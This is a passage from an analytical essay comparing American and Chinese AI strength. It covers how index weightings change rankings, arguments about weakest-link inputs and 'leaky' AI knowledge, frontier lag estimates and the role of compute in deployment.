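| Infrastructure | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| Score with default weights | | 24.3 | 23.2 |
| Score with research and economy both at 9 | | 23.2 | 23.9 |

Country A leads with the default weights and Country B leads with the alternative. Real scores are close enough for a change in weights to reverse a ranking. In 2023, Britain led India by 1.7 points, and Britain earned 2.6 points because its parliament mentioned AI more often than any other.

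America's first place is much more secure. The United States also came first on the tool's three narrower indices, for innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement, so no weighting of the three would put China ahead. China would lead only under a narrow choice of indicators, such as papers and patents alone. Dividing the indicators by population changes the ranking more, putting Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States third. Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool* lets users change the weights, so they can easily see which rankings depend on them.

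The next edition, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), extended the data to 2024 and cut the number of indicators from 42 to 23, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*. India rose from fourth place to third, which Indian news outlets reported as a sign of its growing strength. But India's score fell from 25.54 to 21.59 (the later score is from Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper), and it passed Britain because Britain's score fell further. Since both the data and the method changed, the two rankings can't show whether India improved.

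The American score rose from 70.06 to 78.6 between the same two editions, while China's fell from 40.17 to 36.95. The index showed the American lead widening while the gap between the two countries' best models on Arena narrowed sharply. Such an index is a poor guide to how good a country's models are, though it may still describe the breadth of the country's AI activity.

Adding up inputs also assumes that a country can make up for a shortage of one input with plenty of another. *The Weakest Link*, by ARI, an American advocacy group that favours more government action on AI, argues instead that chips are useless without electricity, data and people to build the models. Suppose one country scores 90 for compute and 10 for talent, and another scores 50 for both. Their averages are the same, but if the weakest input sets the limit, the second country's overall score is five times as high.

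ARI uses this idea to warn that China may have the advantage in energy, data and talent. By the same reasoning, those advantages would do little for Chinese developers as long as chips remain their weakest input. Qian makes this argument about electricity.

### Whether leads leak

The strongest argument against expecting inputs to produce a lasting lead is that rivals learn quickly from the leader. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge is so "leaky" that a leader who speeds up often helps competitors speed up too.

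- Publication: Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
- Open release: DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had trained R1.
- Copying outputs: a developer can train its model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
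- Hiring and theft: researchers take what they know to new employers, and spies can break into companies that are less well protected than nuclear laboratories.

A release can also help rivals even when the leader reveals almost nothing about its methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that this approach would work, and o1 showed that it did. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

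Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last. The United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, and the makers of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, have kept theirs. They attribute these exceptions to the huge investment, industrial capacity and hands-on manufacturing knowledge required. They argue that AI spreads more easily, through papers, paid access to models and the movement of researchers. They also think that o1 shifted the competition from compute, where America was strong, toward algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate.

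The lag data support part of this argument. If Chinese developers had to discover every method for themselves, they would probably be much more than seven months behind, given how much less compute they have. But we would expect leaks to leave a follower a few months behind rather than put it in front, since a developer can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet. Epoch's finding that American models have held the frontier continuously since 2023 fits that pattern. More than a year after R1, CAISI still put China's best model eight months behind.

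The exceptions also weaken the argument more than Arbel and Tokson acknowledge. They cite lithography machines as an example of a lead that lasted, and advanced AI chips depend on those machines. If methods leak within months but the ability to make chips takes decades to copy, the lasting part of an AI lead is the part that depends on chips. Arbel and Tokson come close to this conclusion when they write that a sustainable lead may depend on chip design, lithography, data centres and power.

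Chinese companies behave as if compute were holding them back. Buyers smuggle chips, and companies rent large numbers of them abroad, which they would have little reason to do if better algorithms could replace hardware. Better algorithms can also increase the demand for compute. A reasoning model that writes ten times as much text per question needs about ten times as much compute to answer it.

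Compute matters even more for deployment, which does not have the diminishing returns that limit training. Twice as many chips can serve about twice as many users with the same model. With seven times as much compute as China, American companies could answer seven times as many questions using models that need the same computation per answer, even if the best model in each country were equally good. If Chinese models needed half as much computation per answer, the advantage would be 3.5 to 1. A lag of seven months would not reflect this difference, which could matter more to an economy or an army than a small gap in test scores.

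The usefulness of that capacity depends on demand, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that it will make anyone dominant. Customers switch easily between models, and many care more about price and reliability than about having the best model. Chinese companies have had to learn to do more with fewer chips, which helps them sell cheaply.

The remaining disagreement is about whether AI could make a short lead permanent by speeding up AI research itself. Arbel and Tokson think that returns would diminish here too, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader until rivals caught up. The Council on Foreign Relations, however, suggests that AI-assisted development is already widening the gap. If this effect is strong, the lag should grow each year even when the compute ratio stays the same. A lag that stays near seven months while American companies automate more of their research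 would be evidence against a strong effect.
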